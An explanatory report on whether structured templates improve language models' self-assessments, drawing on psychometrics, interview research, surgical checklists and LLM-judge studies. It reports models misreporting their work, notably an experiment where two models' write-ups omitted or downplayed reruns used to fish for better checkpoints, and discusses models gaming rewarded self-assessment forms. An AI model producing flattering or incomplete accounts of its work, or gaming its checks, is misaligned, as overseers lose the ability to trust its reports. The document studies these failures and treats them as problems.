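# Structured templates for model self-assessment: do they make it more reliable?

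## What a structured self-assessment is and how its reliability is measured

A self-assessment is a language model's report on its own work, such as whether an answer is correct, how good a piece of writing is, or whether an action was safe. The request for one can be open ("review your answer and report any problems") or use a template, a fixed format that sets the questions, their order, the evidence to give or the permitted answers. Templates have long been used with people. Employers, for example, predict job performance better when they ask every candidate the same questions than when they hold a free conversation. It is less clear whether language models benefit in the same way, because a model can fill in a form fluently without checking anything.

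A recent experiment by the research group Epoch AI is an example of open-ended reporting going wrong. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way to train a language model. The experiment compared their methods with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's brought no improvement.

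The write-ups gave a better impression of the work than the transcripts did. Both models had repeated near-identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance, and the transcripts show that both recognised this. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some measures, while Sol's left them out. Little in either write-up was directly false. A form with a line for the number of runs would have prevented the omission, but the models could still have entered a false number.

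In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models became less accurate when they reviewed their answers and tried again with no outside information on whether the first attempt was right. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on school mathematics problems after one review and to 89.0% after two, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on common-sense questions. Earlier papers had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing, so models had no chance to change answers that were already right. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the review request on GPT-4-Turbo, and it scored lower than on its first attempt with all three.

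Newer models improve their answers on some tasks when they review them. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models and found that review removed about 66% of errors on a type of logic problem where solutions are hard to find and easy to check. The gains were smaller on expert-level multiple-choice questions, and for three of the five models they could be due to chance. Review also introduced more errors where answers were harder to check. It changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong on the logic problems, and up to 13.25% on other reasoning tasks.

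Models have become very good at finding faults in work that someone hands them. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, report that the best model's detection rate for errors in policy research papers rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months, on a test set with a single error per paper. Models can be worse at correcting their own output. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often 14 models went on to reach the right answer. The rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply, and adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap. Tsui had planted these errors. When Tsui instead took errors that models had made and not corrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models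 may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

### One answer, assessed twice

Suppose a shop cuts an $80 price by 25% and later raises the reduced price by 25%. A model answers that the final price is $80 because "the two changes cancel out", but the correct price is $75. In a free-form review, the same model might write that the reasoning is clear and covers both changes, and that the answer is correct. Here is a short template for the same answer, filled in honestly.

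| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Recalculate each step from the question. | $80 less 25% is $60. $60 plus 25% is $75. |
| 2. Quote the reason given in the answer. Does it hold? (yes/no) | "The two changes cancel out": no, the second 25% applies to $60. |
| 3. Does the answer state a price in dollars? (yes/no) | Yes |
| 4. Score. 1: right result, every step justified. 0.5: sound method, minor slip. 0: wrong result or a false step. A "no" in field 2 means 0. | SCORE: 0 |

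This small form combines five kinds of structure.

Fixed questions determine what the assessment covers. If one of them asks about arithmetic, every assessment includes an entry on it, whereas a free review may skip it. However, a judge (a model that scores outputs) may ignore whatever the form leaves out, a risk that the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes.

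Anchored levels define what each score means. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a report on a model for mathematical proofs, uses three levels much like those in field 4: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Anchoring can also be partial. A prompt for checking mathematical answers in *$V_1$* (2026) describes only five levels of its 1-to-10 scale, so the model has to interpret the difference between a 6 and a 7.

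The evidence should come before the verdict because a language model writes its text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. If the score comes first, the checks that follow can't influence it and can easily become a justification for it. Both of those templates put the checks or the list of issues before the score.

Machine-readable syntax lets a program pick out the result, for instance from a line that begins "SCORE:". A developer can request the syntax in the prompt or enforce it by constrained decoding, which blocks every token (a word or part of a word) that would break the format. Constrained decoding guarantees the format of an entry but doesn't affect whether the entry is true.

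The last kind is a rule for combining items, such as the one in field 4. Without that rule, averaging the two yes/no fields would give the wrong answer half marks for stating a price in dollars. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* makes the general point that a weighted sum treats each criterion as an independent contribution, while in real rubrics some criteria are preconditions for others.

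Experiments often change several of these at once. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, compared free reflection with an enforced template in a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 100 questions it had got wrong on its first attempt. Accuracy was 50% with free reflection and 38% with the template, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The template added a list of five error types, an instruction to name only the first fatal error, and enforced syntax, so we can't tell which of them lowered accuracy, if any did.

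### Reliability, validity and calibration

Reliability is the extent to which repeated or parallel assessments of the same thing agree. Classical test theory, the standard account in psychology, splits an observed score X into a true score T and a random error E, where T is the average that the procedure would give over endless independent repetitions. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, of a discussion of reliability coefficients, define reliability as the correlation between two parallel tests, which equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores:

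reliability = var(T) / var(X) = 1 − var(E) / var(X)

The term "true score" is misleading because it means the score a procedure consistently gives, whether or not that score is correct. If a model overrates long answers in the same way every time, that bias is part of its true scores and does not lower its reliability.

Validity is the extent to which an assessment tracks what it is meant to measure. A common index is the correlation between the scores and an independent outcome, such as whether the answers were in fact correct. Random error weakens that correlation, by a formula that *A standard for test reliability in group research* traces to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

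observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the assessment × reliability of the outcome)

When the outcome measure has no error, its reliability is 1. Because no correlation exceeds 1, the assessment's validity then cannot exceed the square root of its own reliability. For example, an assessment with a reliability of 0.49 can have a validity of at most 0.70.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual results. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% certain are right. Calibration differs from validity. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and always states 70% confidence is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

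The statistical argument for several items in place of one overall judgment rests on the Spearman–Brown formula of 1910. For k comparable items with a mean correlation of r between them,

reliability of the total = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Five items with a mean correlation of 0.3 give a total score with a reliability of 1.5 / 2.2, or 0.68. A single item has a reliability of 0.3, so using five raises the ceiling on validity from 0.55 to 0.83. Reliability rises because the items' random errors partly cancel in the total, while whatever the items have in common adds up. The gain from each added item shrinks quickly, and a reliability of 0.90 would take 21 items.

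### When the items share an error

The items may correlate for reasons other than the quality of the answer. Suppose their correlation is 0.3, of which 0.1 comes from quality and 0.2 from an unrelated error that affects every item, such as a general impression that the answer looks competent. The formula still gives a reliability of 0.68 for five items, but quality accounts for only 23% of the variance in the total, and validity is 0.48. As more items are added, reliability approaches 1, but validity approaches only 0.58.

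Psychometricians disagree on how to describe this case. Some argue that correlated errors can push the usual coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, above the real reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt reply that the derivation of classical test theory rules out correlated errors, so alpha keeps its properties. On either view, a high alpha is not evidence of validity.

The halo effect is a well-known shared error in which a general impression affects the ratings of separate traits. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 model judges that scored essays. The trait scores still had a mean correlation of 0.26 after a statistical model had removed what it could explain, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. For trained human raters, the correlation was close to zero on one set of essays and about as high as the models' average on another. A common precaution is to have the judge score one criterion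 at a time, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method to reduce the halo effect. This helps little when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, because the same gap can affect each separate judgment.

A panel of different models provides fewer independent judgments than it has members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence bears on another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39. The formula 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), which has the same denominator as Spearman–Brown, makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong. A single model's answers to the items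 in a self-assessment seem unlikely to be more independent than the verdicts of these separate models.

A reliability coefficient also doesn't show how accurate a judge is. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten elements. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, yet the reliability coefficient was 0.52 for both its verdicts and the correct ones. Independent errors at the same rate would have lowered the coefficient to 0.47, but the judge's errors came in clusters, and clustered errors count as agreement. In simulations with a constant error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on which answers were marked.

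In the extreme case, the model always ticks "pass" on the form. Repeated assessments then show 100% simple agreement, although the correlation is undefined because the scores do not vary. The form is worthless because good and bad work get the same entry. Zhou's experiment came close to this: 96 of the model's first 100 diagnoses of its failures were "formatting mismatch". Their syntax was flawless, but the model mostly did not name the real errors in retrieval or inference.

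Readers can detect such a form only by comparing its entries with correct labels, separately for good and bad work. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent, whereas a form with "pass" on every line would accept 100%. It rejected 0.1% of the elements that were present, so nearly all its errors were too lenient.

### Templates in the prompt and templates in training

A template used only in a prompt does not change the model. Zhou used a template this way, enforcing its format during generation. If a developer instead scores the completed form during training and rewards the model for it, the model learns to write whatever entries get the highest reward.

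When Shao and colleagues only prompted their model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to rate the proof as correct even where a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They then trained the model with a reward that gave proof quality a weight of 0.76 and accurate self-assessment a weight of 0.24. After training, the proofs the model scored highest were considerably better than its average proof, as measured by the team's verifier. During the verifier's own training, a correct score could earn full reward even if the flaws it listed did not exist, so the team added a second check on whether they did.

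Four positions on structured self-assessment follow from all this.

- Templates make models better assessors, as they did human interviewers, because they put the same questions every time and tie the scores to evidence.
- Models fill in templates without doing the checks, so a form makes their judgments look more careful and leaves them as unreliable as before.
- Templates become a target once training rewards the entries, and models learn to raise the score without improving the work or the honesty of the report.
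- Developers should reward a report for its accuracy alone and leave its format to the model.

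## What structured interviews, anchored scales and checklists did for human judgment

Much of the case for templates comes from research on job interviews. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer talks freely with the candidate and forms an overall impression. In a structured interview, the employer decides beforehand what to ask, how to rate the answers and how to turn the ratings into a decision.

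An employer hiring for a complaints line might learn from a job analysis, a study of what people in the job do all day, that staff spend much of their time calming angry customers. The employer would therefore ask every candidate to describe a time when they dealt with an angry person. Interviewers would rate the answers on an anchored scale. A 5 might mean that the candidate found and dealt with the cause of the anger, a 3 that they stayed polite but passed the problem on, and a 1 that they argued. A fixed rule, such as adding up the ratings for all the questions, would then give the overall score.

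These are four of the 15 components of structure that Campion, Palmer and Campion listed in 1997. Others include longer interviews, note-taking and training for interviewers. Few interviews have them all, so two "structured interviews" can have little in common. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, counted the components in 104 interviews from the research literature and found an average of about six. In 74% of these interviews every candidate got the same questions, and 66% had anchored scales, but only 11% used a statistical rule to combine the ratings.

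### The Israeli army's interview

The best-known example dates from 1955, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, then a 21-year-old lieutenant in the Israeli army, had to replace its system for interviewing recruits. According to RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011), interviewers chatted with each recruit for fifteen minutes and then decided where the recruit would do well, and their predictions were very poor.

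Kahneman gave the interviewers detailed questions on specific topics and had them rate six traits, such as punctuality. He told them to score each trait as accurately as they could and "leave the predictive validity to me". According to Ross Clennett's *Recruiters have much to thank Daniel Kahneman for although its mostly ignored* (2024), the sum of the trait ratings predicted soldiers' performance far better than the interviewers' overall evaluations had under the old system.

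Kahneman kept the overall impression but moved it to the end. After rating the traits, the interviewers closed their eyes and then wrote down a general evaluation. "Intuition is okay, but you don't want to have it too early," Kahneman explains in UBS's *Daniel Kahneman*. His 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* reports that this late impression predicted performance about as well as the sum of the six ratings. Waiting lets interviewers draw on the ratings when forming an impression that could otherwise affect every rating.

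The story is limited evidence because it comes mostly from Kahneman's own recollections and because the new interview changed the questions, the ratings and the order of judgment at once. Later research compared the two kinds of interview across many employers and jobs.

### How well interviews predict job performance

For many years, the standard figures for the validity of interviews, meaning their correlation with job performance, came from Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of research on hiring methods. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explain why they think many of those figures were too high. They first published their own estimates in 2022.

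| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In the new estimates, structured interviews have the highest average validity of all the methods. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen candidates will do the job better about 64% of the time when an interview's validity is 0.42 and about 56% of the time when it is 0.19, compared with 50% for a candidate picked by coin toss.

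Some of the estimates fell because newer data had come in. Others fell because Sackett and colleagues rejected the way in which earlier researchers had corrected for range restriction. This problem arises when an employer hires only the people who interview well. The scores of the people hired are then all high and close together, so they correlate only weakly with performance, even if the interview was good at separating strong applicants from weak ones. Statisticians estimate the correlation among all applicants with the formula

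corrected correlation = ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the people hired, and u is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among the people hired. If r is 0.30 and applicants' scores are one and a half times as spread out, the corrected figure is 0.43.

The correction makes sense when researchers interview applicants, the employer hires by the results, and the researchers measure performance later. But in about 80% of the studies, the researchers interviewed current employees. The employer had hired them on some other basis, so their interview scores were usually almost as spread out as those of applicants. Earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies) took an average value of u from the research on applicants and applied it to both groups. In the example, they would have reported 0.43 for a study of current employees,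 when 0.30 was about right.

Oh, Le and Roth objected that range restriction can also matter in studies of current employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only if the interview correlates above 0.70 with whatever the employer originally used to select people, and the employer hired at most one applicant in ten. They consider it implausible that the average study met these conditions. They made no correction where they had no sound basis for one, so some of their figures may be slightly too low.

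The dispute affects the absolute figures more than the ranking of the two kinds of interview. Structured interviews lead unstructured ones by 0.13 in Schmidt and Hunter's estimates and by 0.23 in the new ones. Levashina and colleagues list twelve meta-analyses of interviews, all of which favoured structured interviews.

The results also vary a lot between studies. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the middle 80% of structured interviews have validities between 0.18 and 0.66. An interview at the bottom of that range predicts no better than the average unstructured one. They suspect that part of the variation comes from design quality, since employers write their own interviews and some take shortcuts. A particular template may therefore not help, even though templates help on average.

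### Agreement between interviewers

Structure could raise validity by making interviewers more consistent, since random error in the ratings limits how valid they can be. Conway, Jako and Goodman analyzed 111 measures of agreement between interviewers in 1995 and found that standard questions had a stronger effect on agreement when interviewers met the candidate separately than when they sat on one panel. Two people who hold separate unstructured interviews may ask about different things, while members of a panel hear the same answers whatever the questions are.

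Conway, Jako and Goodman also found that several ratings of each candidate helped when a fixed rule combined them, but found no evidence of a benefit when interviewers combined the ratings in their heads.

*Employment Interview Reliability* gives newer figures from 125 measures of agreement and more than 32,000 people. Average agreement was 0.74 for interviewers on the same panel and 0.44 for interviewers who saw the candidate separately. The panel figure somewhat overstates reliability because if a candidate has a bad day or tells a misleading story, the whole panel sees it, and the shared error counts as agreement. Separate interviews give a better idea of whether a candidate would get the same score again.

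### Anchored scales in appraisals and in interviews

In 1963, Smith and Kendall described a careful way to write anchors, which they developed with nurses. One group of nurses named the qualities that a rating should cover and gave examples of good, average and poor behaviour for each. Another group saw the examples without their headings and assigned each one to a quality. Smith and Kendall dropped any example that the nurses did not reliably assign to its original quality. Nurses then rated how good the behaviour in each remaining example was, and the examples they agreed on became the anchors.

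Many employers adopted anchored scales for performance appraisal, in which supervisors rate their staff. Landy and Farr reviewed the research in 1980 and concluded that the format of the scale made little difference to the quality of the ratings. They proposed that researchers stop comparing formats and study how raters arrive at their judgments.

Anchored scales have done better in interviews. Levashina and colleagues report a meta-analysis by Taylor and Small (2002) of 19 studies in which interviewers asked candidates about their past behaviour. Average validity was 0.35 with anchored scales and 0.26 without them. Agreement between interviewers was 0.77 with the scales and 0.73 without them.

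The small gain in agreement cannot account for the gain in validity. By Spearman's formula, a rise in reliability from 0.73 to 0.77 would raise a validity of 0.26 only to about 0.27. Levashina and colleagues suggest that anchors taken from the job also direct the interviewer's attention to behaviour that matters in it. But the anchors may not be the cause. Taylor and Small compared interviews with anchors to other interviews without them, and employers who take the trouble to write anchors may also write better questions.

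Experiments that changed only the scale would settle this, but there are few. In one, Maurer (2002) found that anchored scales made ratings more accurate and raters more consistent. With these scales, people who knew the job well rated no better than people who did not. Reilly and colleagues (2006) found that ratings on a five-point scale were less open to bias related to applicants' disabilities when all five points had anchors than when only the top and bottom points did or none did.

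The research does not firmly establish why anchors helped interviewers more than supervisors. One possible reason is that an interviewer compares an anchor with an answer the candidate has just given, while a supervisor has to compare it with memories of a whole year's work and may also want to avoid an argument with the employee. If so, anchors should work best where the evidence is in front of the rater and the rater has no stake in the score.

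### Surgical checklists

A checklist requires less judgment than a rating scale, because each item is either done or not done. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity, asking about allergies and counting the sponges. The team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

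*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Staff carried out all of six basic safety measures for 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2%.

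There was no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. Besides the form, each hospital also had a local project leader and management support, and staff received lectures, written material or direct guidance.

A far larger test followed in Ontario, where from July 2010 hospitals had to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted one. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

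The two results for deaths are closer than they look. The confidence interval for Ontario runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so a modest benefit is possible. In the 2009 study, most of the fall in deaths came from the hospitals in poorer countries. In the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. The results for complications are harder to reconcile. The complication rate fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in those four hospitals but hardly changed in Ontario, although the Ontario figures come from administrative records, which can miss complications.

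Urbach and colleagues offer several explanations. Staff in the 2009 study knew researchers were watching the results, and people often work more carefully under observation. Hospitals that see an improvement are also more likely to publish. Teams in Ontario may not have used the checklist properly. The province did not require team training, and most other studies with large benefits had combined the checklist with training or used much more extensive checks.

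Ontario's hospitals reported a checklist compliance rate of at least 98% in every period after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* covers an editorial that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote about the study, and its title gives the main doubt about such figures. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was also mandatory, but teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by 77% for patients whose team completed the whole list and did not fall for the others. Much of that difference is probably due to which patients got a full check, for instance if teams skip items in emergencies.

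Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, watched recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen and compared them with the patients' records. A nurse ticks off the 28 items of the department's own version of the checklist on a computer. The records showed 89% of the items as complete, but on the videos staff addressed only 47% of them aloud and at the right time. In nine of the operations, the team skipped the final round of checks entirely.

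Staff may have checked some items silently, so the real share could be higher than 47%. But a silent check doesn't ensure that the whole team has the information, which is part of the checklist's purpose. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* describes a more extreme case at a hospital it calls Mbile, where a single nurse ticked the boxes according to what seemed to have happened or quietly asked individual colleagues. In the study's British hospitals, staff read the items aloud, but some colleagues carried on with other tasks.

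Shallow compliance in people means filling in the required fields without doing the checks. A nurse with a screen full of boxes and a busy room may do this without bad intentions, because ticking a box takes less time than getting everyone to stop and listen. The checklist seems to help patients when teams carry out the checks, but a completed form is weak evidence that they did.

### How applicants respond to structure

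Job applicants have a motive to mislead because they want the job. Structured interviews reduce how much applicants' self-presentation affects their ratings, though they don't stop applicants from trying to present themselves well. In a meta-analysis by Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009), the correlation between verbal tactics, such as self-promotion or flattery, and interviewers' ratings was 0.27 in interviews with little structure and 0.17 in highly structured ones. For non-verbal tactics, such as smiling and eye contact, it fell from 0.40 to 0.30.

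Some self-promotion in interviews is honest, since good candidates have good things to report, so Levashina and Campion (2007) looked at faking, which ranges from embellishing a story to inventing one. Most of the undergraduate applicants in their research faked to some degree, but they did so less in structured interviews.

Follow-up questions increased faking, although the researchers had expected them to expose false answers. Applicants explained afterwards that they had learned from the follow-ups what kinds of answers were important. A detailed template could have the same effect, because the person filling it in can infer from every field what the assessor wants to see.

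Although requests for detail can backfire, applicants fake less on written questionnaires about their past experience when the form asks them to elaborate on their answers. Levashina and colleagues hypothesize that the type of request matters, and that questions such as "Who can verify this?" or "How many people were in your team?" should reduce faking. They leave it to others to test this.

Four studies found that telling applicants beforehand what the interview measures also raises their ratings. In one study, the ratings also predicted performance better, perhaps because applicants could recall more relevant experiences. Higher scores after people learn the criteria therefore don't prove gaming, and the important test is whether the scores still predict performance.

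### Structured methods for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies also teach their analysts structured techniques, though these have less research behind them. In *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*, Lanir and Kahneman (2006) describe an early attempt to apply one to a current question, when Israel's foreign minister wanted a separate analysis of the outlook for the region. According to the article's introduction, knowing when and how to use such techniques is "a continual challenge" for American analysts.

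A common technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst makes a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks whether the evidence fits each explanation. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop people from settling on one idea early and noticing only what supports it.

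Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested the technique in 2018. They gave a problem with known probabilities to analysts who had just learned the technique and to others from the same intake who used no particular method. The analysts without the technique were slightly more accurate. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts.

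The result fits the findings on interviews, where averaging or adding up ratings by a rule was more useful than leaving people to combine them. The table organizes the evidence, but the analyst still has to weigh it and arrive at a probability unaided. However, this was a single experiment on one artificial problem, which isn't enough to reject a whole family of methods.

### Which components carried the gains

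Most studies compare whole packages of components, and Levashina and colleagues treat the value of each additional component as an open question. But the evidence is better for some components than for others.

Asking about the job itself seems to matter a great deal. The hiring methods at the top of the new ranking mostly sample what people do in a particular job. Personality questionnaires show the same effect, though some versions only add "at work" to each item, according to a research summary by SIOP, the US society for industrial and organisational psychology. Sackett and colleagues' estimates associate this kind of tailoring with a rise in validity from 0.09 to 0.23 for emotional stability and from 0.11 to 0.21 for extraversion. The form is otherwise the same, so its structure cannot explain the difference.

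Asking everyone the same questions makes separate interviewers agree more. Conway, Jako and Goodman's meta-analysis also supports rating several things separately and combining the ratings by a rule, as does, more loosely, the Israeli army's experience. Kahneman recalled that an overall impression formed late did equally well, which suggests that the separate ratings must come first but the final step can take more than one form.

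The timing of the ratings may also matter for fairness. Levashina and colleagues pooled studies of structured interviews and found that those before 1996 rated women and members of racial minorities 0.20 standard deviations lower than other applicants. In later studies the gap was close to zero. Interviewers in the earlier studies more often gave their ratings at the end of the interview instead of after each question. The analysis included only 21 studies, and much else changed over those decades.

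Fixed interview questions help less without a fixed way of rating the answers. In an experiment by Kutcher and Bragger (2004), interviewers were biased against overweight applicants. Structuring the questions reduced the bias, and structuring the evaluation as well eliminated it. Anchored scales probably contribute to such results, but their record in appraisals shows that they don't help everywhere.

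The completed form is the weakest component. Ontario's hospitals filled in their checklists almost perfectly but saw no clear benefit, and in Copenhagen the written records listed nearly twice as many checks as the videos showed.

### Judging others and judging oneself

The success of structured interviews can carry over to self-assessment only to a limited extent, because an interviewer judges someone else and, unlike the applicant, gains nothing from an undeserved high score.

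Levashina and colleagues note that in an interview, applicants describe what they did and the interviewer evaluates the description. On a personality questionnaire, applicants both describe and evaluate themselves. Both formats can have fixed questions and defined scales, so comparing self-ratings with other people's ratings shows how much the choice of judge matters. Levashina and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which observers' ratings of personality predict job performance about twice as well as self-ratings.

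Van Iddekinge, Raymark and Roth (2005) tested how a stake in the outcome affects personality ratings by telling some undergraduates to be honest and others to respond as if they were applying for a job. The students rated themselves on a questionnaire, and experienced interviewers rated them after asking structured questions. Among the honest students, self-ratings and interviewers' ratings correlated at 0.43 for altruism and 0.32 for self-discipline. Among the "applicants", the two sets of ratings did not correlate significantly for any trait. The applicants also got higher ratings from the interviewers than the honest students did, although they distorted their interview answers less than their questionnaires.

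The surgical checklist is closer to self-assessment than the interview is, because the team reports on its own work. Without the videos, the Copenhagen department would have known only the 89% figure. A language model that fills in a template about its own answer is also judging its own work, and models are biased toward work they produced. The interview research applies more directly when a separate judge fills in the form.

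Outside checks may make up for some of this. Employees interviewing for a promotion use fewer tactics to impress than external applicants do, probably because their employer can easily check their claims.

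## The case that templates make models better assessors

Researchers who build rubric-based evaluation for language models make much the same argument as advocates of structured interviews. A judge with no written criteria still applies a standard, but nobody can see it, and it can change from one answer to the next. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes three faults that remain when a judge applies a rubric loosely. The judge may interpret the criteria differently when their wording or order changes. It may justify a score with an explanation that nobody can check against the text. It may also use the scoring scale differently from human graders, for example by being stricter.

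On this view, a good template can correct all of these faults. Fixed criteria stop the standard from drifting, and anchors give a 4 the same meaning for every text. Requiring evidence makes a false verdict harder to write, because the judge has to cite a passage for each criterion it marks as met, and a reader or a program can look that passage up. Even if a careless judge skips a check, the form should at least show a gap or a quotation that doesn't fit.

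### One essay, from criteria to final score

Hong and colleagues illustrate their system, RULERS, with a school essay that urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, an aid programme after the Second World War.

The criteria come from an official rubric with a single scale from 1 to 6. A 4, for instance, means the essay develops a point of view with adequate examples and is generally organised, though it may contain some errors. A model turns this rubric into four traits (position, evidence, organisation and language), describes levels for each trait and writes 20 checklist items. The system then uses this version unchanged for every essay.

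To collect evidence, the system numbers the essay's sentences and paragraphs. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites the text that supports the mark. It gives the item on stating a clear position a 2 and quotes a passage that includes "you should defineatly join the Saegoing Cowboys". It gives the item on grammar and spelling a 1 and quotes "oppurtunity of a lifetime". The system then checks that each quotation appears word for word in the cited sentence.

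The marks for a trait's items determine its level:

level = 1 + 5 × (points earned / points available), rounded to a whole number

If a trait has five items and the essay earns 6 of the 10 points, the essay's level for that trait is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4. The example essay gets a 4 for position and for evidence, and a 3 for organisation and for language.

The average of these levels is 3.5. Hong and colleagues then correct for a judge that is stricter or more lenient than people, using a formula they fitted to 200 essays with human marks. This gives a final score of 4, the same as the human grader's.

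The check on quotations catches an invented quotation but not an irrelevant one, so the judge could still give a 2 and cite a sentence that doesn't support it. A reader could see that mismatch on the form, but not from a bare score of 4.

### Rubrics for judging bug fixes

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a rubric template at Google. An AI system had written 115 patches, which are code changes meant to fix a bug, for 48 bugs. Every patch passed the test that had exposed the bug, but such a patch can still be a bad fix, for instance if it hides the symptom. Three engineers judged each patch and settled their disagreements by discussion, accepting 44 patches and rejecting 71. The model Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the same patches using a rubric for each bug.

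Shi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own totals of "valid" and "invalid" verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

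Gemini also wrote the rubrics, using a template that called for the root cause of the bug, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. With these rubrics, the judge agreed with the engineers on 70% of the patches. About 52% agreement would have occurred by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.38. When Shi and colleagues removed the template from the instructions for writing the rubrics, kappa fell to 0.29.

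The published figures imply that the template made the judge stricter. The judge accepted about 48 patches with the template, 29 of them valid, and about 71 without it, 36 of them valid. With the template, it therefore rejected about 16 more invalid patches but also 7 more valid ones. The F1 score, which combines the share of accepted patches that are valid with the share of valid patches that the judge accepts, was 0.63 in both cases.

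With only 115 patches, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.09, so the drop could be due to chance. It was larger, from 0.52 to 0.33, on the 81 patches where the engineers had agreed from the start.

Human editing made a bigger difference than the template. Engineers revised 44 of 50 draft rubrics, mostly by deleting requirements that a correct fix didn't need, and kappa rose from 0.38 to 0.57. The engineers had used the edited rubrics for their own verdicts, so part of this gain may come from the judge and the engineers working from the same document.

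A preliminary test with human raters supports the claim that a shared rubric stops the standard from drifting. When three engineers each wrote their own rubric, their agreement, measured by a multi-rater version of kappa, was 0.31. Three new engineers who shared a set of rubrics reached 0.66 on the same patches. The original engineers also judged the patches again using a colleague's rubric, and the agreement between each engineer's first and second verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49 by kappa.

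### Which parts of the form help

Hong and colleagues tested RULERS by removing one part at a time, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On the school essays, the full system reached 0.71, which fell to 0.68 when the judge had to interpret the original rubric afresh, to 0.68 without the required quotations, and to 0.66 without the step that matches the spread of the judge's scores to that of human scores. These drops are within the margin of error, but removing a part lowered agreement in all twelve comparisons across four datasets. Removing the quotations made the least difference on every dataset, lowering agreement by between 0.02 and 0.05. The quotations may still be worth requiring because they let people check a verdict, even if they don't make it more accurate.

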